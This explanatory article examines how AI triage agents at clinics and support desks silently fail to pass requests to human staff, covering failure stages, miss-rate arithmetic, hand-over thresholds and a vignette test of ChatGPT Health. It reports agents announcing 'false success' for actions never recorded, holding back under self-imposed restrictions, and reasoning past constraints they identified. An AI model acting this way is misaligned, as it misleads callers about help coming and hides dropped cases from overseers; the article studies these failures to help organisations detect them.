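# How AI agents that triage requests can silently fail to pass them to human professionals

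## What a silent drop is and where it happens

An AI triage agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that receives requests, works out what each person wants, handles some requests itself and passes the rest to staff. Receptionists, nurses, caseworkers and support engineers used to do this sorting, and in many places still do. By late 2026, agents do it on ordinary phone lines and inboxes. The British firm Wavenet sells general practices an agent that answers patients' calls, asks triage questions and files the answers for staff to review (Telecompaper, *Wavenet launches new AI Receptionist for GP practices*). BT has an AI receptionist for small businesses (Moore, 2026, *BT Business wants to help UK SMBs get on board with AI*), and NHS England is extending AI triage inside its patient app (GMJ News, 2026, *NHS Accelerates AI Rollout to Reduce Waiting Times and Improve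 Patient Care*). Some systems do triage without talking to anyone. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at Pinterest that screens images of doubtful quality and picks the ones a human reviewer should look at.

A silent drop occurs when a request that needed a human professional never reaches one and leaves no error or alert. By contrast, if a clinic's phone system crashes, the caller hears a dead line and tries something else, and the clinic learns of the fault within minutes. A refusal can be just as visible if it tells the caller where else to go. Anthropic's default for its Claude models is that they should tell users what they cannot help with, so that users can look elsewhere, and should refer them to emergency services when a life is at risk. Businesses using Claude cannot switch this default off. After a silent drop, the caller believes that help is coming or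 that none is needed, and the clinic's records show a normal finished call.

Engineers have a similar concept. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied 22 incidents in one personal-assistant system and looked for failures whose error signal never reached a human in a usable form. A silent drop may produce no error signal at all, because an agent can misjudge a request while every component works as designed.

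### One call, six stages

A caller might ring a clinic because one calf has been swollen and sore since a long flight. The cause could be a blood clot, so a clinician should hear about it that day. The agent and its software have to understand the words, recognise that the request needs a person, decide to hand the call over and carry out the transfer. Clinic staff then have to acknowledge the request and act on it.

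A phone agent can fail to understand a caller because of one misheard word. If the speech recogniser turns "calf" into "cough", the caller may get advice about cough syrup, or may give up after being asked a fourth time to repeat the problem. In both cases the call ends and the log shows nothing unusual. Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026) describes a patient in serious pain whom a phone agent could not understand and sent to A&E. The patient hung up, and the call appeared as answered in the surgery's figures.

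Or the transcript is perfect, but the agent mistakes the leg problem for a strained muscle and offers a routine appointment in nine days. This failure of recognition is usually called under-triage, which means judging a request less urgent than it is. People do it too. Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and Egerod (2017), in *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description*, studied an out-of-hours phone service in the Copenhagen region and connected under-triage to callers who describe their symptoms in unexpected ways. A caller who says that the leg "feels like a boot that doesn't fit" gives the listener very little to match against a checklist.

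An agent can recognise a problem and still not hand it over. It may note a possible clot and then, because the caller sounds calm, suggest ringing back if things get worse. Two recent benchmarks found this gap between judgement and action, though neither concerns clinic phones. *OptionWorld* (2026) ran six AI systems as long-term personal assistants and classified 1,936 of their failures. In 21.3% the system failed to take or adjust an action that was open to it, and in 18.9% it held back because of a restriction it had imposed on itself. One of the six, Grok, often judged in time that something needed doing and then did not do it. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, describes a related behaviour called "half-acknowledgment", in which the model identifies a constraint and then argues its way past it. This happened in three of the 25 cases examined closely.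 A drop of this kind leaves evidence, since the transcript or the agent's notes may contain the words "possible clot", but nobody has a reason to open them.

Even if the agent decides correctly and calls the software tool that should create an urgent task for the duty nurse, the call can fail. Most broken tool calls return an error or time out, but some appear to succeed. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) calls these silent API failures (an API is the interface through which one program uses another). The agent then tells the caller that a nurse will ring, but no task exists. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for such a mismatch between what an agent announces and what the database holds, such as when an airline agent announces a $686 refund that was never recorded. At a clinic,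 false success may do more harm than a plain failure to offer help, because someone who expects a nurse to ring has a reason to stay at home and wait. Ordinary software can also lose requests in transit. *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG), describes thousands of medical orders that went to a location no clinician could see.

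A task that does arrive waits in a queue until someone takes it. The hand-over is incomplete until a named person or team has accepted the request and there is a record of that acknowledgement. The blog post *The Human Escalation Path Nobody Staffed* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that the line of code that escalates a case is easy to write and test, while the queue behind it depends on who is awake and how many of them there are. A customer who gives up waiting in that queue never appears in the agent's logs. In a second post, *the escalation path that routes back to the agent* (tianpan.co, 2026), one team sends its difficult cases to a queue that people read. Another team later puts an AI triage agent on that queue to shorten it, so the first team's escalations now go to a second machine. Both posts present an engineer's arguments without measurements, but the second failure requires only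 that two teams don't talk to each other.

The sixth stage is action. The clinic's triage team accepts the task at ten to six, the shift changes, and nobody rings. This drop is hard to suspect because the request has an acknowledgement on file and looks safer than at any earlier point.

If a clinician rings back but misjudges the leg, the error is not a drop, because the request reached a professional. The patient may still be no better off. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) examined calls to NHS 111, the English urgent-care line, that a call handler had passed to a clinician. Hospitals admitted 7,931 of the patients within a day. In 1,477 of those cases (18.6%), the clinician had chosen a category less urgent than care within six hours. These were only potential cases of under-triage, because some patients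 may have worsened after the call and most went home within a day of admission.

The stage at which a call is lost also determines where its record ends up. Calls lost at understanding, recognition or decision are among the kept-back requests, which the agent handled or closed without a hand-over. Calls lost at the transfer or later are among the apparent successes, because the agent's log lists them as passed to staff. Finding both kinds of drop requires searching both sets of records.

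### The clinic line in numbers

In an example month, the clinic line receives 10,000 calls, of which 200 need a clinician the same day. The agent hands over 900 calls, including 180 of those 200.

| | Needed a clinician that day | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handed over | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Kept back | 20 | 9,080 | 9,100 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of requests needing a person that the agent hands over. Here the agent handed over 180 out of 200, or 90%. The other 20 are silent drops, which make up 0.22% of the 9,100 calls the agent kept back.

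Overall accuracy is a poor guide to silent drops because, when an event is rare, accuracy mostly reflects how rare it is. The agent was right about 180 urgent calls and 9,080 others, which is 92.6% of the total. An agent that handed over nothing would be right about all 9,800 routine calls and score 98%, while missing every urgent call. The same problem arose in weather forecasting in 1884, when Sergeant John Finley reported that 96.6% of his tornado forecasts for the United States had been correct. As Stephenson (2000) recounts in *Use of the “Odds Ratio” for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, a critic named Gilbert replied that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Finley had correctly forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes, which showed real skill that the accuracy figure hid.

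The table also gives rates for the two kinds of misjudgement. If the agent took all 20 missed calls for routine ones, it under-triaged 20 of the 200 urgent calls, or 10%, which is 100% minus sensitivity. It over-triaged 720 calls, meaning it judged them more urgent than they were. Percentages for under-triage and over-triage can be confusing because different authors divide by different totals. Holmberg, Mani and colleagues (2022), in *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury*, found 47 severely injured patients in Swedish hospitals whose condition had not met the criteria for the highest trauma alert. Those 47 were 11.2% of all patients without that alert, but 28.8% of the severely injured. Similarly, the clinic line's 20 missed calls are 0.22% of the calls the agent judged routine, but 10% of the urgent calls. The larger figure is more useful because the smaller one depends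 heavily on how many routine calls come in. If those doubled, 0.22% would become 0.11%, even though the agent still missed the same 20 urgent calls.

The over-triage rate also depends on the denominator. The clinic's 720 unnecessary hand-overs are 7.3% of the 9,800 calls that did not need a clinician, but 80% of the 900 hand-overs. The first rate shows how often routine callers are handed over, and the second shows how much of the nurses' hand-over work is unnecessary. *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol*, a study of a Norwegian trauma centre, uses the second method because the hospital treats about 3,400 people with minor injuries a year, and counting them all would have dominated the result.

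Comparisons with human triage need the same care. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* (Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues, 2022) puts under-triage in primary care at 10% to 19%. It isn't fair to conclude from this range that the clinic's agent is about as good as the better human services, because the telephone studies behind the range mostly count underestimates among all patients, at every level of urgency. It also isn't fair to compare the range with the agent's rate over all calls, which is 0.2%.

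These figures are correct only if all 900 hand-overs arrive. If 5% of them were lost in transfer, regardless of urgency, the lost calls would include nine more urgent ones. Sensitivity would fall to 85.5%, but the agent's log would still show 900 hand-overs.

### Why nobody sees the twenty

A nurse sees each of the 720 unnecessary hand-overs and can often tell within a minute that the patient only wanted a repeat prescription. Nurses complain, the clinic passes the complaint to the supplier, and the supplier makes the agent less ready to hand over calls. There is no similar pressure to make it hand over more, because nobody routinely reads the 9,100 calls it kept back. Someone who read them at random would find one drop in every 455 calls, on average.

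Silent drops raise the containment rate, the share of contacts that end without a human taking part, which companies often report as a success. The clinic's rate is 91%, which includes the 20 lost patients. If the agent had missed all 200, the rate would have risen to 92.8%.

Learning theorists call this situation "apple tasting" because the learner discovers whether an apple is good only by biting it. In the formal version in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner sees an item's true label only when it has predicted "yes". *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) shows that a model that learns from such feedback may gather too few examples where it wrongly predicts "no", and so never correct itself, however long it runs. On the clinic line, an agent that treats oddly worded symptoms as routine would keep those calls from the nurses. The nurses would never label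 them, so a new version trained on the nurses' labels would make the same mistake.

The problem also arises when people make the decision. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) deals with a child-maltreatment hotline where workers choose which calls to investigate, and outcomes are observable only for those calls. An agent can change how many cases go unseen. At Pinterest, staff review escalated images by default and see the ones the model passes mainly through audit samples. The new model raised the share of doubtful images it passed from 20.48% to 41.99%, which roughly doubled the number that people see only in samples. From those samples, Gao and colleagues could still estimate that the miss rate had fallen slightly. A clinic without an audit could not tell whether its own miss rate had fallen or risen.

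Some drops become known when the patient rings again, complains or goes to a hospital, but this evidence comes late and is often in another organisation's records. Sexton and colleagues had to link phone records to hospital records to find potential under-triage. Their study included only calls that had already reached a clinician, so it left out callers whom the first call handler had told to look after themselves.

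In the system that Wu studied, silent failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the output caught about 70% of them, while the automatic checks mostly showed nothing wrong. These figures come from one system with one operator, and they exclude failures that nobody noticed. The operator also knew what the output should look like, which the caller with the swollen calf does not.

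## When an agent should hand a request to a person

An agent can rarely be certain whether a request needs a person. For example, a caller with a sore calf probably has a strained muscle but might have a clot. How small the chance of a clot must be before the agent may ignore it depends on how bad it would be to miss a clot, compared with handing a strained muscle to a person unnecessarily.

### The cost rule

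Suppose that a human review costs c, that a missed request costs m, and that p is the probability that this request needs a person. If the agent hands the request over, the organisation pays c. If the agent keeps it back, the organisation pays nothing when the request was routine and m when it was not, which averages out at p × m. Handing over is cheaper when c < p × m, or in other words when

p > c/m

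An agent should hand a request to a person when the chance that it is urgent is above c/m, the cost of a review divided by the cost of a missed urgent request. If a review costs $5 and a missed request costs $5,000, the threshold is 0.1%. Keeping a request with a 2% chance of being urgent costs $100 on average, compared with $5 for handing it over. Keeping one with a 0.02% chance costs $1 on average, so the agent should keep it.

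This version charges $5 for every review. If it charged only for the needless ones, since the clinic has to pay for the useful ones anyway, the threshold would be c/(c + m), or 0.0999% instead of 0.1%. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove the equivalent rule that an agent should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − c/m, here 99.9%, and that any other threshold costs more on average.

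With a threshold of 0.1%, the agent should hand over any call it knows nothing about, because 2% of all calls to the example clinic line need a clinician the same day. To keep a call, the agent needs evidence that brings that chance below 0.1%, which means hearing something a routine caller is about 20 times as likely to say as an urgent one. A request for a repeat prescription from someone who feels well might be enough, but the absence of alarming words is not. The agent should therefore keep only the calls it has evidence are safe and pass the rest to a nurse.

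At these prices, using the clinic's agent, with its 90% sensitivity, costs more than sending every call to a nurse. Its 900 hand-overs cost $4,500 and its 20 silent drops cost $100,000, for a total of $104,500. Sending all 10,000 calls to a nurse would cost $50,000.

The $5,000 figure is invented, and a clinic will struggle to agree on a better one. But every threshold implies a figure, even if the clinic never states it. If a clinic pays $5 for a review and lets its agent keep any call with less than a 5% chance of being urgent, it is treating a missed urgent call as a cost of $100.

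The cost of a miss also varies with the request. If a support desk loses $50 when it overlooks a billing error, the threshold for billing errors is 10%, and applying the clinic's 0.1% would waste a lot of staff time. If one call might involve several problems, the agent should add up their expected losses. A 0.05% chance of a clot that would cost $5,000 to miss is an expected loss of $2.50, and a 10% chance of a lost referral letter that would cost $40 to miss is an expected loss of $4. Neither probability reaches its threshold, but the combined loss of $6.50 exceeds the $5 cost of a review, so the agent should hand the call over.

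### From Chow's reject option to learning to defer

Chow worked out this kind of rule for pattern-recognition machines in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The "reject option" lets a classifier abstain when a case is too uncertain, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the cost model behind it. In the standard form, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs a constant c, so the classifier should answer only when its probability of being right is at least 1 − c. If an error costs m instead of 1, the highest acceptable probability of error is again c/m.

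Chow also showed that one can calculate the error rate directly from the reject function, which is the share of cases the machine rejects at each threshold. The clinic could use this to estimate silent drops without reading any transcripts, but only if the agent's probabilities are right. It would add up those probabilities for all the calls the agent kept back, and the sum would be the expected number of drops.

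In Chow's model, each rejection carries a fixed penalty, whatever happens to the case afterwards. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) adds the person who receives the case. When all errors count equally, the optimal system defers whenever the model's chance of being right on a case is no better than the expert's. The expert may also know things that the model doesn't. A nurse, for example, can open the patient's record and hear that the caller is short of breath.

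A supplier who tunes a triage agent in isolation and adds the nurses afterwards may be tuning it for the wrong calls. Mozannar and Sontag give a toy example with two groups of cases, the first of which the expert always gets right. A simple model trained to fit both groups does well on neither. A model trained together with its rule for deferring can leave the first group to the expert and get the second right.

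The cost rule needs only a small change to account for the nurse's reliability. If she recognises a share s of the urgent calls that reach her, a hand-over prevents an average loss of p × s × m, and the threshold becomes c/(s × m). With s at 80%, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. So the chance of staff mistakes is a weak reason to keep calls back, as long as the loss from a miss is far larger than the cost of a review. If nobody reads the queue, s is zero and no probability justifies a hand-over. The clinic should then fix the queue before changing the agent. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a similar formula for a small language model that can pass a problem to a larger one, where the threshold also depends on how often the larger model gets the answer right.

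An agent on the phone can also ask another question before it decides. Shaikh treats this as a problem of optimal stopping, in which each further step has a cost but may settle the matter. In a simulation, a rule that compared only "escalate now" with "finish alone" escalated 68% of problems, most of them at the very first step, and reached 93.4% accuracy. A rule that also considered the value of waiting escalated 40% and reached 96.0%, at lower cost. The steps in the simulation are fragments of text produced under Shaikh's assumptions, so the figures don't carry over to a clinic, but the reasoning does. Asking "Is one leg more swollen than the other?" takes five seconds and can raise or lower the probability a lot. But each question also gives the caller another chance to hang up before the agent passes the call to a person.

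### What a wrong estimate does to the rule

The rule depends on p, which the agent can only estimate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias in these estimates has the same effect as moving the threshold by that amount, and that the expected cost grows with the size of the bias in either direction.

A threshold of 0.1% leaves very little room for error in the estimates. If the clinic's agent estimates every probability 0.4 percentage points too low, it gives a call with a true chance of 0.45% an estimate of 0.05%. The agent keeps that call, at an expected loss of $22.50, when a review would have cost $5. If the estimates are just over 0.1 percentage points too high, every call clears the threshold and the agent hands over everything.

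A needless hand-over wastes at most $5, while keeping back a call that was almost certainly urgent loses nearly $5,000. If the agent's estimate carries no information, the best remaining guess is the overall rate of urgent calls, 2%. That is well above the threshold, so the call should go to a nurse.

Shaikh gives a more general bound. At the right threshold, the extra cost per decision is at most the cost of an error times the average error in the estimated probabilities. For the clinic, this guarantees an extra cost under $5 a call only if the estimates are within 0.1 percentage points of the truth on average. That standard is hard to meet and hard to check. Among 1,000 calls with a true probability of 0.1%, a tester would expect one urgent call but has a 37% chance of finding none. The clinic also can't just ask the agent how sure it is, because the models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju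 tested misjudged their own accuracy, some overestimating it and others underestimating it.

Even a well-calibrated agent may not be useful. If an agent is well calibrated, about 2% of the calls it rates as 2% likely to be urgent turn out to be urgent. If 2% of all calls to the clinic line are urgent, an agent that gives every call that same rating is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the nurses tell which calls are urgent.

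The worst cases are those where the agent is confidently wrong, and the caller whose leg "feels like a boot that doesn't fit" may be one of them. Shaikh simulated such cases by making some of the problems that the small model would fail look exactly like ones it would solve. As the share of disguised failures rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%. A manager watching only the escalation rate would have concluded that the system was improving. No threshold can catch these failures, because a threshold acts only on the estimate, and the estimate looks fine.

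*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) concludes that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. A clinic could use separate thresholds if it found that its agent was reliable about rashes but poor on chest pain.

### Capping the miss rate

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that needs only a score for each call, where higher means more likely to be urgent, and a set of past calls whose correct destination is known. The scores don't have to be true probabilities.

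Suppose the clinic has 500 past calls that clinicians have labelled as urgent, and wants its agent to miss no more than 5% of urgent calls in future. The agent scores all 500. The clinic then lowers the threshold until the number of labelled calls falling below it, the misses, satisfies

(misses + 1) / (500 + 1) ≤ 5%

With 24 misses, the left side is 25/501, or 4.99%, which passes. With 25 misses, it is 5.19%, which fails. So the clinic may use the highest threshold that misses at most 24 of the 500.

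The one added to the 500 labelled calls is the next urgent call, and all 501 are ranked by score. If the new call is the same sort of call as the others, it is equally likely to land at any of the 501 ranks. The agent misses it only if it lands among the lowest 25, which has a probability of 25/501.

A 1% cap requires at least 99 labelled cases, because the left side of the formula is 1/(n + 1) even with no misses. With fewer cases the formula has no solution, and the method falls back on its most cautious setting, which here means handing over every call.

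| Labelled urgent calls | Misses allowed, 5% cap | Misses allowed, 1% cap | Misses allowed, 0.1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 4 | 0 | hand over everything |
| 500 | 24 | 4 | hand over everything |
| 1,000 | 49 | 9 | 0 |

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on images of gut polyps, with a cap of 10% on the share of each polyp that the software could miss. They set the threshold on 1,000 images, checked it on the other 781, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. The miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The method guarantees only that the average stays within the cap, and some splits exceeded it. A clinic that labels 500 calls once and sets a 5% cap will typically have a true miss rate between 3% and 7%, but won't know the exact figure.

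An average over all urgent calls can also hide a total failure on one kind. If 15 of the 500 labelled calls (3%) come from people who describe their clots in unusual ways, the agent could miss all 15 and still meet the cap. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to meet several caps at once by calculating a threshold for each and using the most cautious one. The clinic could set separate caps for clots and chest pain, but each would need its own labelled cases, at least 99 for a 1% cap.

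The guarantee assumes that future urgent calls resemble the labelled ones. A rise in the number of urgent calls of the same kinds does no harm, because the cap is on the share missed. But a new illness may bring symptoms that the agent scores low, or the supplier may replace the speech recogniser or the language model and so change every score. If only the mix of calls has changed, and in a known way, the clinic can keep the guarantee by giving more weight to the kinds of labelled calls that have become more common. For arbitrary changes, Angelopoulos and colleagues offer only a bound that loosens as the new calls become less like the old ones.

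The assumption can also fail on the first day if the clinic takes its 500 labelled calls from the nurses' records, which leave out any calls that an earlier version of the agent kept back. The threshold would then meet its 5% cap on the calls the old agent passed to the nurses, but could far exceed it on the rest. The clinic therefore has to include a sample of the calls the agent kept back, and someone has to read them.

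### Conditions that force a hand-over

All these methods depend on the agent's score. A mandatory trigger is a condition that forces a hand-over regardless of that score. Five conditions are good candidates for mandatory triggers.

Danger to life is the clearest case for handing a request to a person. Anthropic runs a classifier, a small separate model, over conversations on Claude.ai to detect talk of suicide or self-harm. When the classifier flags a conversation, a banner offers the user helplines and a chat with a trained professional, as Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes. The classifier rightly doesn't rely on the judgement of the model holding the conversation, but it is also a learned model and can miss things. Even when the banner appears, the user still has to make contact, so the request hasn't been handed over.

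A caller's request for a person should also be a reason to hand over the call. The agent can act on it without diagnosing anything, and the caller may know something the agent's questions missed. If only one such request in a hundred hides an urgent problem, the risk is still ten times the clinic's threshold for handing over.

Ordinary code should count how many times the agent fails to understand a caller, because it counts better than a language model does. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a working customer-service system in which the model may ask for clarification, but a counter in the software decides when it has to stop asking. On a clinic line, two failed attempts seem like enough reason to hand the call to a person, because an agent that can't understand a caller has no basis for a low estimate of p.

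Code can also detect when a request calls for an action that the agent lacks the authority or tools to take. If the agent can't change a prescription, a request to change one has to go to someone who can. The danger is that the agent instead offers something related that it can do, such as booking a routine appointment, and closes the call.

Finally, legal duties apply regardless of what a review costs. Many jurisdictions require certain professionals to report suspected child abuse, and European data-protection law entitles people to human intervention in some fully automated decisions.

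In the system that Wu and colleagues describe, the model can propose a hand-over, but fixed rules decide whether it is appropriate, taking into account the state of the conversation. A single request is not always enough. This may be sensible for a shop's support desk, but it is dangerous for a clinic, because the code that can force a hand-over can also block one. The clinic's rules should only add hand-overs to those the agent chooses, never remove any.

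### What the developers' own rules require

The companies that make the models have published rules about referral, but these may not guarantee the referrals a clinic needs. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lets a business narrow what Claude will discuss, for instance to bookings, but not switch off Claude's defaults of telling users what it can't help with and referring them in an emergency. The rule on emergencies, as *Anthropic revises Claude’s ‘Constitution,’ and hints at chatbot consciousness* quotes it, also allows Claude to "provide basic safety information" instead of a referral.

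These defaults do protect people, but they cover less than a clinic needs because they only govern what the agent tells the caller. A caller told to ring an ambulance still has to ring it, and no task appears in the nurses' queue unless the clinic's software puts one there. The defaults also apply only when the model recognises that a life is at risk or that it can't help. An agent that mistakes a clot for a strained muscle would conclude that it had helped, so the defaults wouldn't apply.

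OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) similarly separates root-level rules from defaults, which users or developers can override. Its general principles leave particular requests to those more specific rules and defaults. A buyer should find out whether a given referral behaviour is a root-level rule or a default, because a business's own instructions can remove a default, perhaps unintentionally. A clinic should test the finished agent, with all of the supplier's instructions in place, rather than the bare model. OpenAI also describes the Spec as only one part of its safety strategy, because the model's behaviour can't address every risk.

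### Triggers or judgement

A clinic has to decide whether to rely mostly on triggers or on the agent's judgement. Askell and colleagues discuss the general form of this choice and mostly prefer judgement, because rules don't anticipate every situation and do harm when applied rigidly. For example, they worry that if Claude were taught to "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics", even where this doesn't serve the person, it would learn to care more about covering itself than about that person. They also insist that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

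But they name circumstances in which firm rules are better: when errors are severe enough that predictability matters, when judgement may not be robust, and when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. Medical triage by phone meets at least the first two. The third also applies, though perhaps not in the way they had in mind, because a supplier whose contract rewards a high containment rate has a reason to let the agent's threshold creep up. Nobody would see that happen, whereas removing a trigger from the code leaves a record.

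Triggers catch only the problems someone thought to list, so they would miss the boot that doesn't fit. They also fire when they shouldn't. Wu and colleagues built their system partly because customer-service software that puts rules first over-triggers on noisy data. After launch, reviewers judged 89.52% of the new system's sampled sessions correct, against 79.00% for the older system, which retrieved help articles and had no such rules. This result is encouraging for combining a model with fixed code in general, but it isn't evidence about missed hand-overs, because Wu and colleagues had not yet fully labelled which actions, including hand-overs, were correct.

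A clinic can use both triggers and a score, handing a call over if any trigger fires or if the score exceeds the threshold. How much the triggers add depends on whether they catch urgent calls that the score misses. Suppose the agent's score catches 90% of urgent calls and the triggers alone would catch 60%. If the two fail independently, together they miss 4%, and the clinic drops eight urgent calls a month instead of 20. If the triggers catch only calls that the score also catches, the clinic still drops 20. So the most useful new triggers come from reading the calls that the agent missed. A list of the most alarming words is much less useful, because the agent already hands over calls that contain them.

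Frequent false triggers can also be worth tolerating. A trigger that is wrong 99 times out of 100 costs the clinic $500 in reviews for each $5,000 miss it prevents. This holds only until there are so many reviews that some displace others.

### When the nurses can't keep up

The serious objection to everything above is that a threshold of 0.1% may send thousands more calls to the same few nurses. They fall behind and start to skim, and the caller with the clot waits behind 40 people who wanted a repeat prescription, no better off for having been handed over. The cost rule doesn't account for this because it is applied to one call at a time and sets the cost of a review at $5 however many there are. When the nurses are busy, each review also delays everyone behind it, and the $5 doesn't include that delay.

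The objection is right about the burden of hand-overs, and the rule can account for it. If the nurses can handle only 900 hand-overs a month, the agent should rank calls by expected loss, p × m, and pass on the top 900, which amounts to raising the threshold. Mozannar and Sontag mention a related approach, selective classification, which limits the share of cases a system may reject but sets no penalty for rejection.

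The ranking also shows what the shortage costs. If the 900th call has a 0.5% chance of being urgent, reviewing the next one would prevent an expected loss of nearly $25. At three minutes a review, an extra nurse-hour covers 20 calls and prevents expected losses of up to $500, for $100 of reviews. A manager should see that calculation before saying that the clinic can't afford a lower threshold. At the same prices, the clinic could even afford to review all 10,000 calls, which would take 500 hours a month, or roughly three full-time nurses.

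Hiring more staff takes time. Meanwhile, a clinic can put doubtful calls in a ranked queue instead of dropping them. Callers who are likely to have a clot go to the top and those with a one-in-a-thousand chance go to the bottom, so urgent callers don't wait behind the rest. But a busy clinic may never reach the bottom of the queue, so every entry needs a time limit, after which it moves up or somebody rings the caller.

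Reviews can also be shorter. In the system that Wu and colleagues describe, the staff member who takes over sees the customer's message, the relevant conversation, the agent's attempted reply and the evidence it retrieved. A nurse with a similar screen could clear many calls in well under a minute. If this cuts the cost of a review to $1, the threshold can drop to 0.04%, below the original 0.1%, even if she catches only half of the urgent calls. Because she would miss the other half, the quick review suits calls that the agent would otherwise have kept, and calls more likely to be urgent should go straight to a full review. She also needs the caller's own words, because a summary such as "leg discomfort, no red flags" would pass the agent's mistake on to her.

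Better models can reduce needless hand-overs without raising the miss rate. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) describes building the cap on misses into a model's training, instead of setting the threshold afterwards as is usual. On tumour images, this cut the false-positive rate by 23% to 42% on average while keeping to the same caps. If a triage agent could match that, the clinic's 720 needless hand-overs would fall to about 420 to 550. Outlining a tumour is very different from understanding a phone call, so a clinic shouldn't plan its staffing around those numbers.

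## Tests of AI medical triage on written cases and volunteers

The number of urgent calls a clinic loses depends largely on how well its agent recognises them. The easiest way to measure this is to write descriptions of patients (which medical researchers call vignettes), ask doctors how urgently each patient needs care, and compare the AI's answers with theirs. A small team can collect hundreds of answers in a few days without putting patients at risk.

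### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began the test they describe in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 vignettes, two for each of 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. One vignette in each pair gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs.

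The researchers ran each vignette in 16 variations. The patient was a man or a woman, was Black or white, and either did or did not face an obstacle to getting care, such as poor insurance. The vignette either did or did not include a misleading remark about how serious the problem was. This produced 960 responses, each in a fresh conversation. The prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

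Three physicians independently used published guidelines to set the correct level for each vignette, and they agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). They accepted only one level for half of the vignettes and either of two neighbouring levels for the rest, which were called "edge cases". One edge case was a suspected deep vein thrombosis, the clot that the caller with the swollen calf may have.

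Four of the vignettes with a single correct level were emergencies. In 33 of the 64 responses to them (51.6%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also over-triaged patients who could have stayed at home in 83 of 128 responses (64.8%), mostly by suggesting a routine appointment and never by sending them to the emergency department. It was much more accurate in the middle of the scale, where 93.0% of responses were correct when the patient needed a doctor within weeks and 76.9% when the patient needed one within two days. In the edge cases it usually chose the less urgent of the two acceptable levels, but only three of 480 responses were less urgent than the physicians considered safe.

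The four emergency vignettes covered only two conditions. In one, a 36-year-old man with asthma had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. ChatGPT Health under-triaged him in 28 of 32 responses. In the other, a 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes had early diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin turns the blood acidic. ChatGPT Health under-triaged him in five of 32 responses, all to the version of the case that included laboratory results. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery), none of its 128 responses under-triaged the patient. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is likely to progress.

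Some of the wrong answers described the danger correctly but gave it too little weight. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health called the patient's raised carbon dioxide "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but cited as reassuring that he was "still speaking in full sentences". In the diabetes case, it identified "mild" or "early" ketoacidosis and recommended outpatient care, although ketoacidosis is an emergency by definition. A clinic could find some of these failures by checking the agent's notes for dangers not reflected in its triage decision.

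The misleading remarks mattered only in the edge cases. There, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) with a remark and eight of 240 (3.3%) without one, so shifts were four times as common with a remark. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). This ratio compares odds rather than frequencies, and it comes from a statistical model that compares each vignette with itself. The raw odds differ by a factor of about 4.5.

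Some of the remarks from friends and relatives were false alarms, though news coverage of this result focused on those that played symptoms down. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 shifts that followed a remark stayed within the range the physicians accepted. Such remarks can clearly change a borderline recommendation, but there is only weak evidence that they put patients in danger.

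Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect, but the samples were too small to rule one out. The results are compatible with an under-triage rate up to 14 percentage points higher for Black patients.

The suicide alerts may be the most worrying result. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with the US crisis line number, 988, when a user may be suicidal. One vignette described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, and in none of 16 when it also contained normal blood tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues then added five more scenarios, for a total of 14 vignettes. The banner appeared for four of the 14 vignettes and in none of the 160 responses to the other ten. Where the patient had a method in mind, it appeared for only one vignette in six. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers,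 points out in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that talking about a method is a sign of more immediate danger.

If a clinic used this kind of alert as a mandatory trigger, an irrelevant blood test could stop it from firing. The clinic should test its triggers as carefully as the agent's judgement, including on messages padded with harmless detail.

### OpenAI's reply and a retest

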